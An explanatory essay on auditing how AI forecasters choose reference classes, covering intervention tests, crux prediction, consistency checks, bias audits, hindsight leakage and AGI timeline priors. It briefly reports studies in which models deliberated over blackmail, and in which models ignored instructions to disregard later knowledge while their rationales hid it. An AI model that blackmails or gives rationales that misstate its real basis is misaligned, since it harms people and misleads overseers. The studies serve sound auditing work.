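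The simplest test is to run the forecaster 30 times on the same evidence, record which reference class each rationale relies on, and compare the average forecast for each class. Suppose that for the kitchen, 18 rationales cite the builder's record, with an average forecast of 74%, and 12 cite the record for old houses, with an average of 41%. The averages differ by 33 points, which a user who saw only one run would miss.

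This test needs no intervention, but it can't show whether the class or the forecast came first. A run that would have forecast 41% anyway might have cited old houses because their record fitted that number. If every run cites the same class, the test can't measure that class's effect. The evidence also has to be the same for every run. If runs do their own searches, those that cite old houses may also have found bad news about the plumber, which could have changed their forecasts.

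### Supplying another reference class

An auditor can find out whether the class affects the number by choosing it for the model.

1. Pick two classes from the admissible set and count the cases in each.
2. Add the first count to the saved evidence and run the forecaster many times.
3. Replace it with the second count, in the same words and the same place, and run the forecaster again.
4. Compare the change in the average forecast with the change in the base rate.

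A natural scale for step 4 is *log-odds*, the natural logarithm of the odds, so a probability p has log-odds of ln(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 50% has log-odds of 0, and lower probabilities have negative log-odds. The response is

change in the forecast's log-odds / change in the base rate's log-odds.

Suppose the supplied base rate goes from 10% to 30% and the forecast goes from 12% to 18%. The base rate's log-odds rise from −2.197 to −0.847, a change of 1.350. The forecast's rise from −1.992 to −1.516, a change of 0.476. The forecast therefore moved 0.476/1.350 = 0.35 times as far as the base rate in log-odds.

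We can use log-odds to work out what a faithful forecaster would have done. If the model really started from 10% and moved to 12% because of the details of the case, those details multiplied the odds by about 1.23. Applying the same factor to a base rate of 30% gives a forecast of 34% and a response of exactly 1, but the model forecast only 18%.

A response near 0 suggests that the class had no effect on the forecast, and one near 1 suggests that it determined the forecast apart from a constant adjustment. Values in between have to be compared with the method described in the rationale. A response of 0.35 is about right if the method was to weight three classes equally, but it is a bad sign if the method was to start from a single class. There may also be good reason for a model to give one of the supplied classes more weight than the other, in which case the response reflects its assessment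 of the classes as well as the numbers. The measure is undefined for base rates of 0 or 100%, which have no finite log-odds, so an auditor should first adjust them with something like Laplace's rule.

The response can also be above 1. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked models whether German texts were written by a person or by AI, and changed the stated share of AI texts from 20% to 80%. Six models with only their initial training on text moved their answers 0.06 to 0.51 times as far as the stated share moved. After further training as assistants, five of the six moved their answers 1.3 to 3.9 times as far. Laubrock calculated these figures from the probabilities the models assigned to each answer word, not from written forecasts, but they show that a model can respond strongly to a stated share without using it sensibly.

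The wording of a prompt can also change a model's answer. When Laubrock's prompt stated the human share first instead of the AI share, one model's response fell from 3.8 to 2.0, although the information was the same. Jhang introduced new facts with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In 13 of 15 set-ups, the second wording moved the models' probabilities by 2 to 9 points less. An auditor should therefore try several wordings and report the range.

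Even a response of exactly 1 doesn't show what caused the original forecast, because the test measures how the model responds to a class that someone gives it, and no one gave it a class for the original forecast. A model that uses any base rate in its prompt will pass this test, even if its first forecast came from a market price and it added the builder's record later. Conversely, a model that did start from the builder's record may ignore a supplied class because it has already found a better one.

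### Removing the base-rate passage

An auditor can get closer to the original forecast by editing the reasoning that led to it. This requires the full reasoning and a system that lets the auditor restart the model partway through. The auditor deletes the sentences that give the base rate, any later references to them, and the final number, then has the model continue from the remaining text and give a probability. For comparison, the auditor separately deletes a passage of similar length about something else and has the model continue again. If deleting the base rate changes the forecast no more than deleting the other passage, the base rate probably had little effect on the forecast.

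Models often ignore edits made to their reasoning by hand. *Thought Branches* (2025) tested this on reasoning in which models decided whether to blackmail someone or report wrongdoing. Handwritten replacements had almost no effect on the decision, while replacements the same model generated at that point had much larger effects. An auditor should therefore have the model rewrite the passage many times and keep the versions that don't mention the base rate. Even then, the model can recalculate the rate from evidence it still has, so this test is better at showing that a passage mattered than that it didn't.

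### Correcting a miscounted base rate

Some rationales contain a count that an auditor can check. Suppose the AI forecaster writes that the builder finished nine of the last ten jobs on time, but the record shows eight. The household can correct the figure and ask for the forecast again. As a control, it should also ask for a forecast with the sentence reworded but the nine unchanged. The correction lowers the base rate's log-odds by 0.81, so the same measure applies. A forecast that started at 85% should fall to about 72% if it depended entirely on the record.

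This test gives the model only true information and requires no judgment about which other class would be defensible. But it works only when the rationale contains an incorrect count. The rationale for the Nigerian strike forecast, for example, contained no count.

A forecast that doesn't move is also ambiguous, because the model may have used the right count all along. According to the overview of unfaithful reasoning, models sometimes write down a mistake and correct it internally without mentioning it. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) runs the same kind of test in reverse. It inserts errors into a model's reasoning, measures their effect on what follows, and concludes that the effect depends on how difficult the task is. A model that used its written count on a hard question may therefore not use it on an easy one.

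### Asking the model what its forecast depends on

All these tests take many runs, so it would be easier if a model could identify the assumption that mattered. Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this in October in *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* They define a *crux* as a question on which a model's runs disagree and whose answer could have changed the forecast. They used 15 Metaculus events with about 30 runs each and 59 college basketball games with nine runs each.

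For each pair of runs, a language model listed the cruxes, meaning the factual questions on which the two runs took different sides. Separately, the researchers asked a model to predict the cruxes without seeing any run. They took 25 cruxes from each list, grouped those with the same meaning, and measured the share of groups that contained cruxes from both lists. For comparison, they shuffled the labels showing which list each crux came from. They also tested cruxes taken from a single run.

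| Questions | Source of the cruxes | Shared groups | Shared groups after shuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus events | Predicted in advance | 40% | 71% |
| Metaculus events | One run | 49% | 44% |
| Basketball games | Predicted in advance | 13% | 39% |
| Basketball games | One run | 19% | 25% |

The predicted cruxes did worse than the shuffle, which shows how much two lists would overlap if they came from the same pool. The gap means that the models disagreed about different things than they expected to, not that random questions would have been better predictions. For the question of whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy, the predicted cruxes included whether it would keep enough cash, but the runs differed over more specific evidence, such as the restructuring of a rival, Spirit Airlines.

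The missing search results may explain part of the gap on Metaculus events, because the predicting model saw none of what the runs found. They can't explain the basketball gap, because the same model made both the forecasts and the predictions there, and it had read all the scouting reports. Asking for more specific cruxes reduced the basketball gap by about a third but didn't increase the overlap. The study also counted every crux equally, so the models may have missed mostly minor ones.

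Cruxes from a single run were closer to the disagreements across runs, but in basketball they matched only 29% of the cruxes found by comparing runs. If the household asks a model in advance which assumption will matter, the answer can serve as a list of things to look into, but comparing runs is a better way to find out what the forecast depends on.

Comparing runs has a serious limitation, though, because it can't detect the effect of a reference class that every run uses. If all 30 runs use the builder's record, they don't disagree about it, so it isn't a crux by this definition, even though it could be the main reason the forecast is 78% instead of 35%. Only supplying the record for old houses would show whether it is.

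### Checks on the text and on related forecasts

Some easier checks leave the forecaster's evidence unchanged. In Prophet Arena, the benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, a language model rated forecasts on 100 events, including how well each probability fitted the reasoning behind it. On a scale from 1 to 5, GPT-5 averaged 3.97, Gemini 2.5 Flash 3.67, Grok 4 3.48, Claude Sonnet 4 3.39 and Llama 4 Scout 2.37. People who rated 170 of the predictions differed from the language model by less than half a point on average. That agreement is close enough to separate Llama 4 Scout from the others, but the smaller gaps among the other four are hard to trust.

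A poor rating is useful because it identifies forecasts that need explaining, such as 78% after an argument for 40%. A good rating is only weak evidence of faithfulness, since a model that chose its number first and then wrote an argument to fit should also score very well. The forecast might also have come from market prices in the prompt, even when the reasoning discussed only the news.

*Consistency checks* compare a forecaster's answers to related questions, and can find contradictions before the outcomes are known. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) used three rules. The probabilities of an event and its opposite must add up to 100%. The probabilities of several outcomes must also add up to 100% if exactly one of them has to happen. A candidate can't be more likely to win by at least five points than by at least one.

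Yuan and colleagues applied these rules to a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 with web search. The average squared error was 0.047 for an event and its opposite, which corresponds to a total about 22 points away from 100%. For sets of several outcomes, it was 0.224, or about 47 points. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* found that most models handled such relationships well. The results may differ because Prophet Arena's models forecast all the outcomes of an event together, while Yuan and colleagues asked about each one separately, as most users would.

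A model can produce such a contradiction by switching reference classes. It might use the builder's record to put the chance that the kitchen will be ready on time at 80%, then use renovations of old houses to put the chance that it will be late at 70%. The two add up to 150%, so at least one must be wrong, and the household can see this months before the deadline.

The check doesn't show which forecast to change, but the rationales can help. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to read groups of related forecasts with their rationales and revise the probabilities. The revisions reduced contradictions by 82% to 90% and improved the Brier score by 9.3%, compared with 2.7% without the rationales. The rationales evidently contained information about which forecasts to trust, whether or not they described how those forecasts were made.

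A forecaster can also pass every consistency check with a poor reference class. If it uses the builder's record for both questions, it will answer 80% and 20%. These add up to 100%, so it passes the check even if the kitchen's age makes a delay very likely.

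## Testing a forecaster for biased choices over many questions

The builder's record is a defensible class, so even if the 78% forecast for the kitchen really did come from it, that one forecast can't show that the choice was biased. A pattern could appear over a hundred kitchens. A forecaster who always uses the builder's record is following a consistent policy, but one who switches between builders' records and house records, and always ends up with whichever is higher, is biased, even though a reviewer might accept each choice individually.

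### Variation, lean and error

An audit of many questions could show three things, each of which needs its own evidence. The first is that the forecaster's choices vary at random, so that it uses the builder's record in one run and the record for old houses in the next. The second is a *lean*, meaning that the chosen classes have higher or lower base rates on average than the other defensible classes. The third is that the lean makes the forecasts less accurate.

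Random variation in a forecaster's choices can reduce its accuracy more than a consistent bias does. Suppose a forecaster publishes whatever base rate it finds, and the true chance is always in the middle of the defensible range. Its choices are 5 percentage points too high on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. These errors add 0.05² + 0.1² = 0.0125 to its average Brier score, four-fifths of it from the variation. If the choices vary between runs on the same question, averaging several runs removes much of the variation but doesn't reduce the bias.

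### Running the audit

An auditor could measure the lean in six steps.

1. Choose a set of unresolved questions and fix their wording.
2. Ask people who won't see the forecasts to draw up an admissible set for each question and work out the base rate of every class in it.
3. Run the forecaster, and require a record of the class it used, the time window, the count, the source and the alternatives it rejected.
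4. Remove all probabilities from the rationales and ask coders to match each one to a class in the admissible set.
5. Subtract the median base rate of the admissible set from the base rate of the chosen class. The result is the *gap*.
6. Test whether the average gap differs from zero, first over all questions, then by topic and by who gains from a high or low number.

For the North Korean missile question, the record might look like this.

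| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Class | 102-day periods under Kim Jong Un |
| Time window | March 2012 to June 2019 |
| Count | 10 of 26 periods had a medium-range or longer launch |
| Source | CSIS launch database |
| Rejected alternatives | The current pause, earlier long pauses, all periods since 1984 |
| Base rate | 39%, by Laplace's rule |

The seven defensible base rates for that question had a median of 15%, so the gap is +24 points.

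The coders must not see the numbers, because rationales are often vague. "The country's recent record" could mean the period since 2012 or the pause since 2017, and a coder who has seen 39% could choose the period that fits it. Language models could do most of the coding, since AI scorers have agreed with each other fairly well on similar tasks, but people should check a sample. If a rationale uses a class outside the admissible set, the auditor should count its cases and report it separately, since dropping it could remove the strangest choices from the audit.

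The list of rejected alternatives is the least reliable entry. A model can make up the list after settling on a forecast, so the auditor should also keep a log of the model's searches and calculations. Even the stated class may not be the one the forecast was based on, and the audit measures only the class that the forecaster reports.

Subtracting the median also causes a problem when most of the base rates are low and a few are much higher. The seven North Korean base rates average 22%, so a forecaster who picked among them at random would have an average gap of +7 points from the median without preferring high numbers. The auditor can calculate the gap expected from random picking and subtract it, or use ranks instead.

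*Peer Group Choice and Chief Executive Officer Compensation* (Larcker, McClure and Zhu, 2019) used ranks to study how US companies set their chief executives' pay. Boards often justify this pay by comparing it with the median at a group of similar companies, which they choose themselves. The researchers calculated the median pay for every group that a board could reasonably have chosen, based on criteria such as size and industry, and found the percentile of the chosen group's median among them. A board that picked at random would average the 50th percentile, however skewed the pay figures were.

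The record should also include any weights and adjustments, because they can bias a forecast even when the forecaster chooses ordinary cases. House appraisers face a similar task when they value a home from recent sales of comparable homes. *Contract Price Confirmation Bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2016) studied 8,533 foreclosed homes that had two appraisals within six months. The first appraiser worked before there was a buyer, and the second knew the price in the buyer's contract. The second appraisers tended to choose comparable sales with average prices above the contract price. They also adjusted those prices upward more, and gave the expensive sales more weight when a plain average would have fallen short of the contract price. Their valuations were 4.2% higher on average than the first appraisers', after accounting for changes in local prices.

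*The influence of contract prices and relationships on appraisal bias* (Eriksen, Fout and colleagues, 2019) later identified the weights as the main source of the bias. An audit that recorded only which sales the appraisers used would therefore have missed most of it.

### How many questions the audit needs

The number of questions depends on how large a lean the auditor wants to detect and how much the gaps vary. For a two-sided test at the 5% significance level with an 80% chance of detecting the lean, the usual approximation is

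questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation / lean)².

The first factor is about 7.85. If the gaps have a standard deviation of 10 points, detecting a 5-point lean requires 7.85 × (10/5)² = 31.4, or about 32 questions.

Suppose the auditor instead wants to show from outcomes that forecasts are 5 points too high. Outcomes are either 0 or 1, so they vary much more than the gap between two base rates does. If events happen 20% of the time, the standard deviation is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4, or 40 points. The test then needs 7.85 × (40/5)², or about 500 questions.

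| Lean, or average error in the forecasts | Questions needed to detect it from the gaps | Questions needed to detect it from outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 8 | 126 |
| 5 points | 32 | about 500 |
| 2 points | 197 | about 3,100 |

The auditor can also measure the gaps as soon as the forecasts are ready, but may have to wait months or years for the outcomes.

The 10-point standard deviation is an assumption, because nobody has measured it for AI forecasters. The defensible base rates for the North Korean question alone ranged from 8% to 46%. If the gaps had a standard deviation of 20 points, detecting a 5-point lean would take 126 questions.

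These numbers also hold only if the questions are independent. Ten questions about the same country's missiles give much less information than ten about different subjects, and 30 runs on one question show only how the forecaster handles that question.

Testing by topic takes more questions still. An auditor needs about 32 questions in each topic to detect a 5-point lean there, and about 63 in each of two topics to detect a 5-point difference between them. If the forecaster has no lean in any of ten topics, an auditor who tests each one separately still has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The auditor should therefore decide in advance which topics matter most, and correct for the number of tests.

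### A lean is not yet an error

The smaller audit needs only 32 questions because it compares the forecaster's choices with other people's choices instead of with outcomes. But the median of an admissible set isn't the true probability. If builders' records predict delays better than the age of the house does, and most builders are punctual, a forecaster who uses those records will be right despite having a positive average gap.

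Research on executive pay shows how hard a lean can be to interpret. Larcker and colleagues found that the typical board's chosen group was at the 88th percentile of the groups it could have chosen. Critics say boards pick highly paid groups to justify high salaries, while boards say they have to compete with those companies for talent. The researchers therefore examined how the companies performed later. In about a third of cases, a higher percentile was associated with worse performance. These companies had weaker governance and less talented chief executives, which suggests their boards had chosen the group to justify the salary. The other two-thirds appeared to be competing for talent.

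Albuquerque, De Franco and Verdi (2012), in *Peer Choice in CEO Compensation*, also concluded that most of boards' lean toward highly paid peers rewards talent. They estimated that the part linked to talent affected pay two to almost ten times as much as the part linked to weak governance. But Faulkender and Yang, in *Is Disclosure an Effective Cleansing Mechanism?*, found no evidence that companies with a stronger lean went on to earn higher returns than others in their industry. All three groups found the lean, but they disagree about how much of it is a mistake.

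Forecasting has a clearer standard of success, because most questions eventually resolve. Even so, showing that the median would have been more accurate can take many questions. Suppose the forecaster says 25% every time, the median is 20%, and events happen 20% of the time. The median has the better expected Brier score only if the true frequency is below 22.5%, halfway between the two. The auditor needs about 2,000 questions to show that the frequency is below that midpoint, because the difference is only 2.5 points.

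Even then, the choice of class may not be the cause. A forecaster could choose reasonable classes and then adjust every forecast too far upward. The auditor should check whether the forecasts are too high mainly on questions with large positive gaps. If they are too high by the same amount on the other questions, the adjustments are probably the cause.

### Who draws up the admissible set

The main objection to this audit is that whoever draws up the admissible set is as free to choose classes as the forecaster. An auditor who leaves out a few classes with high base rates will lower the median and find a lean that another auditor wouldn't.

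In research on chief executive pay, companies' measured lean toward higher-paying peers was more than three times as large with one statistical model as with another. Albuquerque and colleagues compared the pay at each company's chosen peers with the pay at peers that a model predicted it would choose. The chosen peers paid their chief executives 13.3% more on average when the comparison used one earlier study's model, but only 3.7% more when it used another's.

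Several people can independently list reference classes, and the auditor can then calculate the forecaster's average gap against each list. If the gap is 4 to 6 points in the same direction on every list, the forecaster's bias probably doesn't depend on one auditor's taste. But people who read the same books may leave out the same classes, and so may five language models for the same reason, so the auditor should ask experts with different backgrounds.

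An auditor could also have two people list alternative reference classes, one trying to show that the forecaster leans upward and the other trying to show that it doesn't. Both would follow rules fixed in advance, such as a minimum number of cases. If the forecaster still leans upward compared with the defender's list, the lean is hard to dismiss. If it doesn't, the result is ambiguous, because a resourceful defender can often find enough classes with high base rates to make almost any choice look moderate.

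Reporting the whole range of defensible base rates, as a multiverse analysis does, avoids the need to agree on where the middle is. If a forecaster picks the highest of five defensible base rates on 60 questions out of 100, the pattern is clear, since random picking would give about 20. But which rate is highest still depends on the list, so someone could hide the pattern by adding one class with an extremely high base rate to each list.

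These methods make the result less dependent on one person's judgment, but the audit still needs a list. For one important question, whether the forecaster leans toward whoever benefits, the auditor can do without it by comparing the forecaster with itself. The auditor runs it twice on every question, telling it in one run that the client hopes for a high number and in the other that the client hopes for a low one. The difference between the two gaps is

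(chosen rate in run 1 − median) − (chosen rate in run 2 − median) = chosen rate in run 1 − chosen rate in run 2.

The median cancels out, so it doesn't matter who would have drawn up the list. The study of repeat appraisals works similarly, because it compares two valuations of the same home and doesn't depend on knowing which comparable sales were the right ones. That study wasn't randomised, though, and a contract price is also evidence of what a home is worth, so it is reasonable for an appraisal to move somewhat toward it. A client's hopes are usually much weaker evidence of whether an event will happen.

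The comparison detects only biases that change with the client's interests. If a forecaster picks base rates that are too high no matter who is asking, the difference between the two runs will be zero.

An auditor who can't assign incentives may still be able to compare people who have different ones. *Analysts' choice of peer companies* examined the companies that stock analysts use as comparisons in their reports. On average, the analysts chose companies with high valuations, and how strongly they favored them varied with the analysts' incentives and ability. The study treats this as only partial support for the idea that analysts choose strategically, since analysts with different incentives may also differ in other ways.

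### When the forecaster already knows the answer

If an auditor gets the 500 outcomes they need from questions that have already resolved, a model with access to those outcomes can choose the reference class that fits each one. For example, if it has information that the Nigerian lecturers' union did not call a new strike, it can start from the ten-year record instead of the record after warning strikes, and its rationale will still look sensible.

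Hindsight of this kind can make a forecaster look both unbiased and skilled. Suppose an event happens on 20 of 100 questions and the median base rate is always 20%. A model that has partly memorized the outcomes picks a class with a 40% base rate when the event happened and a 15% base rate when it didn't. Its average gap from the median is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 5 = 0 percentage points, so the audit shows no bias. If the model uses those base rates as its forecasts, its Brier score is 0.09, compared with 0.16 for the median.

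Telling the model to ignore what it knows doesn't solve the problem. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, researchers told nine models to use only what was known before January 2023. The models still did much better on questions that had resolved before their training data ended than on later ones, and the instruction closed only 48% of the gap. A comparison of two models suggests that the gap wasn't just due to later questions being harder. On questions from late 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136 and GPT-5.1, whose training data ended earlier, had 0.204. On questions that resolved after both models' training data ended, GPT-5.1 was slightly better.

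The rationales gave almost no sign of this, as more than 98% contained no reference to anything after the permitted date. Models trained to reason at length made the fewest such references but had a larger gap than the other models.

Asking a model what it knows isn't reliable either. In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models multiple-choice questions about past US economic figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. GPT-5 answered 76% correctly, compared with about 27% for guessing, but claimed to know the answers to only 38%. When the researchers told it to answer as if the current date were before the outcome, the share of answers it claimed to know fell from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy hardly changed.

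Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) found in *Fake Date Tests* that the date in a prompt can also change how a model interprets the same evidence. They gave three models the US interest rate, growth and inflation at 80 dates between 2005 and 2025, and asked for forecasts one year ahead. They then repeated each request with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. Both versions told the models to ignore any training data from after a cutoff three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction should have made similar forecasts either way, but all three models' forecasts differed between the two versions.

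The figures for November 2008 showed low growth, low interest rates and fairly high inflation. When given the real date, the models mostly interpreted these figures as the start of a recession. When given the 2030 date, they emphasized inflation risks more and forecast higher growth, inflation and interest rates. In effect, the date changed which past episodes seemed relevant. DeepSeek-V3.1 often explained why it expected a recession without mentioning any real event from the period, so those rationales would not have revealed the effect.

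This test shows that the models ignored the cutoff, but not necessarily that they used the outcome. By November 2008, a real forecaster would also have known about the financial crisis. Models can also respond to a date for unrelated reasons, although Eliseev and Seleznev found that changing one future date to another usually made much less difference. A second test, which moved the cutoff to the forecast date, produced a clearer case of hindsight. Qwen3 cited the oil price collapse of late 2008 and early 2009 when forecasting from August 2008, although the collapse had barely begun at that point.

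Hindsight can also affect the count, even if the model chooses a suitable class. For the Federal Reserve study *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recall past economic growth without using later information. When growth in the following quarter was unexpectedly strong, the model tended to recall stronger growth for the quarter it was asked about. They call this evidence preliminary because it appeared only after they controlled for recent growth and professional forecasters' expectations. The model also mixed first-published figures with later revisions, which a forecaster at the time could not have seen. In a backtest, an auditor should therefore supply the figures available on the forecast date instead of letting the model recall them.

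Even a model with no memory of the outcome can get help from the questions and the search engine. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, give the example of a question from 2021 about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to 100. In a 2025 backtest, a model that knew the date could work out that the answer was no, because the question could not have resolved yes until 2026, when she would have turned 100. At least 3.8% of the questions in one published dataset and 10% in another gave away the answer in a similar way.

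Limiting searches by date doesn't remove all hindsight either. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" and allowed only results from before December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's virology institute, probably because the search engine had learned from what people looked for during the pandemic. An agent backtested on a question about epidemics could therefore find laboratory accidents sooner than it would have in 2018 and give them more weight as past cases.

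Some researchers try to find and remove leaked questions afterwards. Spiro flagged the 154 of 568 questions on which all three models gave the correct answer more than 95% probability. This rule catches questions whose answers the models confidently recall, but also some that were just easy. It would miss a question where hindsight only moved a model from a reference class with a 20% base rate to one with a 40% base rate.

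The safest audit uses questions that are still open. If waiting for the answers would take too long, Paleka and colleagues suggest using events after the model's release rather than after the stated end of its training data, which is only a guideline. They also recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the time of the test.

### Published audits and disclosure

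As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an audit of this kind for an AI forecaster. The closest AI study, *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), showed models the same past cases labelled as approvals, labelled as denials or without labels, and measured how their decisions to approve or deny a request changed. It used only close calls, which were requests the models approved between 25% and 75% of the time when shown no past cases. An audit of forecasters could similarly focus on questions whose defensible base rates are far apart. But the researchers or a search tool supplied the past cases, so the study doesn't show which ones a model would choose.

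No forecasting platform or company appears to require forecasters to disclose their base rates and the reference classes they rejected. Metaculus comes closest. *Announcing the AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* said that a bot's forecast would count only if it came with a rationale, but that the rationale would not affect the prize. The rules of the *Spring 2026 AI Forecasting Benchmark Series* (2026) also require bots to post a comment explaining their reasoning, but a bot could comply without naming any past cases.

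Ye and colleagues already instruct an agent to be explicit about how solid each piece of evidence is, and a developer could easily add a request for the count, its source and the rejected classes.

The British government's *Green Book supplementary guidance* tells people who appraise government projects to correct their estimates for optimism, using data from past or similar projects. For broad categories of project, it also gives standard percentages to add to costs and timescales when there is no better evidence. This leaves less room to pick a convenient class, but a broad category may not suit an unusual project. Homes England, the government's housing agency, has published a workbook that takes a standard cost schedule and produces a forecast based on past projects.

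Disclosure may not change how people choose, though. Since December 2006, US companies that use a comparison group to set executive pay have had to name the companies in it. Faulkender and Yang followed these groups for four years, starting with ones that most companies had chosen before they knew about the rule. If anything, the tendency to choose highly paid peers grew, as companies added higher-paying peers and dropped lower-paying ones. It did not grow at companies where large institutional investors held more of the shares, perhaps because those investors were checking the lists.

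## Reference classes in forecasts about AI itself

Forecasters who disagree about advanced AI may have to wait decades to find out who was closer, compared with months for a missile test. Their reference classes also differ far more than the seven defensible ones for North Korea. Many of their forecasts concern *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), which Davidson's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* defines as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. There are no past cases of AGI, so forecasters have to use past cases of something else.

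| Past cases | What they suggest about advanced AI |
|---|---|
| Earlier general-purpose technologies, such as electricity and the internet | Large effects that take decades to spread |
| The agricultural and industrial revolutions | A jump to much faster economic growth |
| Failed predictions of doom or of a new world | Almost no chance of anything so dramatic |
| Recent trends in AI's own performance | Rapid gains for as long as the trends last |

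These classes apply partly to different questions. The history of electricity is evidence about how quickly people adopt an invention, but not about when engineers will build AGI.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky

The best-known dispute over reference classes for AI is between the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI. In a 2007 blog post, quoted in a reader's comment on Yudkowsky's dialogue *The Outside View's Domain* (2008), Hanson argued that most ways of overcoming bias amount to letting an outside view overrule an inside view. His reference class for AI was the great accelerations in economic history, when farming and then industry each made the economy grow much faster. He extrapolated that the economy would double every one to two weeks in the next era. By Yudkowsky's account, Hanson also advised against adjusting this estimate with arguments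 about how a self-improving AI would work, because the adjustments would probably make it worse.

Hanson's advice is useful because people can always find a reason to think their own case is special, as Kahneman's textbook team did. In the dialogue, the character Plato warns that if forecasters can make exceptions, every software manager will claim their project is unlike all the others.

Yudkowsky replies that the evidence for the outside view comes from tasks such as homework and Christmas shopping, which change little from one time to the next. Hanson had only a few economic transitions to compare with AI, and they differed greatly from each other and from AI. Yudkowsky expects the outside view to become less accurate as the past cases become less similar, until careful reasoning about causes does at least as well.

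Yudkowsky also objects that forecasters assume part of their conclusion when they choose a reference class. Another writer had dismissed a coming AI transformation by classing it with other beliefs in the arrival of a new world, which he said had a 0% success rate. Yudkowsky answered that he could just as well compare self-improving AI with the origin of life, which would make any forecast of business as usual look absurdly cautious. He called this exchange "reference class tennis". Even the outcome might not settle the dispute, because whatever happens, someone can say afterwards that AI turned out to resemble their class.

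The rate in the 0% class could not have been higher, because nobody would be around to record a successful prediction of human extinction. The class also counts what people believed, so it is weak evidence about what a particular technology can do.

Yudkowsky prefers to argue about mechanisms, because people who disagree about how something works can look for evidence, which they can't do if each insists on their own reference class. Plato reasonably replies that a poor estimate may still be the best available. Someone who has only watched humans sleep should use that to guess how long a cat will sleep, though with less confidence. He also reasonably notes that two people who argue about mechanisms may end up agreeing on something false. One reader objected that the dialogue treats analyses of social transitions as superficial analogies. If economists can explain why farming and industry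 sped up growth, Hanson's class is supported by more than a resemblance.

In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference Class Forecasting* (2023), Kahneman advises using several reference classes and thinking more if their statistics disagree. For advanced AI they disagree enormously, so forecasters who follow his advice end up arguing about mechanisms again. But Yudkowsky says that his causal reasoning supports only vague predictions, such as that some AI will eventually improve itself very quickly. Such predictions don't give a probability for a particular decade, which a funder or government may need to make a decision.

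### What people mean by "outside view"

Kokotajlo once urged people to use the outside view more, but later decided that the term did more harm than good. *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) lists methods he had heard people call the outside view, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, intuitively correcting for a suspected bias, and doubting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses of the term involve a reference class.

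Kokotajlo objects that people use the good reputation of reference classes to justify methods that the forecasting research never tested. He would drop the terms "outside view" and "inside view" and name the method instead. For example, an AI system in the *Financial Times* test listed market prices under "outside view", which he would have called deference. He reserves "reference class" for a large sample of closely similar cases and calls anything looser an *analogy*. Hanson's economic transitions and Yudkowsky's origin of life are analogies by that standard.

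One reviewer replied that people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy", and that asking what a speaker means would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder proposal sensible but stood by his own. Another reviewer still found the distinction between inside and outside views useful, because the methods on Kokotajlo's outside list rely on patterns while those on his inside list rely on mechanisms. The methods don't always divide this way, though. Ajeya Cotra's model of AI timelines appears on both lists, and so does trend extrapolation, which Kokotajlo counts as an inside view when it comes with an argument for choosing that trend.

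### From reference classes to a yearly chance

Kokotajlo cites Tom Davidson's work as an example of using the term "outside view" with actual reference classes. Davidson's 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, treats each year of AI research since the field began in 1956 as a trial that could have produced AGI.

After 64 failures, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about 20% by 2036. But the rule starts from a 50% chance in the first year, which implies a 91% chance that researchers would have built AGI within ten years of starting. Davidson therefore replaces the 50% with a much lower first-year chance, 1/N, which he chooses with the help of reference classes. After n failed years, the chance of success in the next year is

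1/(N + n/v).

The number v sets how firmly the forecaster holds the starting estimate, with higher values making failures count for less. Laplace's rule is the case where N is 2 and v is 1. When v is 1, the chance of success within the next t years simplifies to

t/(N + n + t − 1).

For N = 300, n = 64 and t = 16, this is 16/379, or 4.2% by 2036. The same formula converts a reference class's success rate into a value for N. If a quarter of comparable projects succeed within 100 years, then 100/(N + 99) = 0.25, so N is about 300.

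Davidson used four classes. The third column applies the formula to his first-year chances.

| Reference class | First-year chance | Chance of AGI by 2036 | Davidson's view of the class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | 1/3000 to 1/50, cautiously 1/300 | 0.5% to 12%, cautiously 4.2% | Most informative |
| High-impact technologies that scientific fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, or below 1/300 on a stricter assumption | Below 8.9%, or below 4.2% | Weakly informative |
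| Developments that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Below 7.7% | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | About 6.4% | Least informative |

For the first class, he lists 11 successful research efforts with a median completion time of 75 years. He adjusts for having listed only successes, but has to guess by how much. He considers all four arguments fairly weak. He chose these classes because he could derive a number from them, not because they were the most relevant. His preferred range for the first-year chance is 1/1000 to 1/100.

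The class of transforming developments resembles Hanson's, which he used to estimate how fast the economy would grow after the next transition. Davidson instead uses the rarity of such transitions to cap his estimate of the chance of one in any given year, which is compatible with Hanson's growth estimate.

The rate for mathematical conjectures has the best data, but it comes from a time when people did all the work. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, describes how AI had solved hundreds of important open problems by October 2026. A forecaster who still used the old rate would assume that AI had not changed mathematics.

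The forecast also depends on what counts as a trial. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in total research effort, or in the computing power used to develop the largest AI systems, instead of each year. He expected both to grow quickly, so the years to 2036 would contain many more trials.

| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High | High, with a start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
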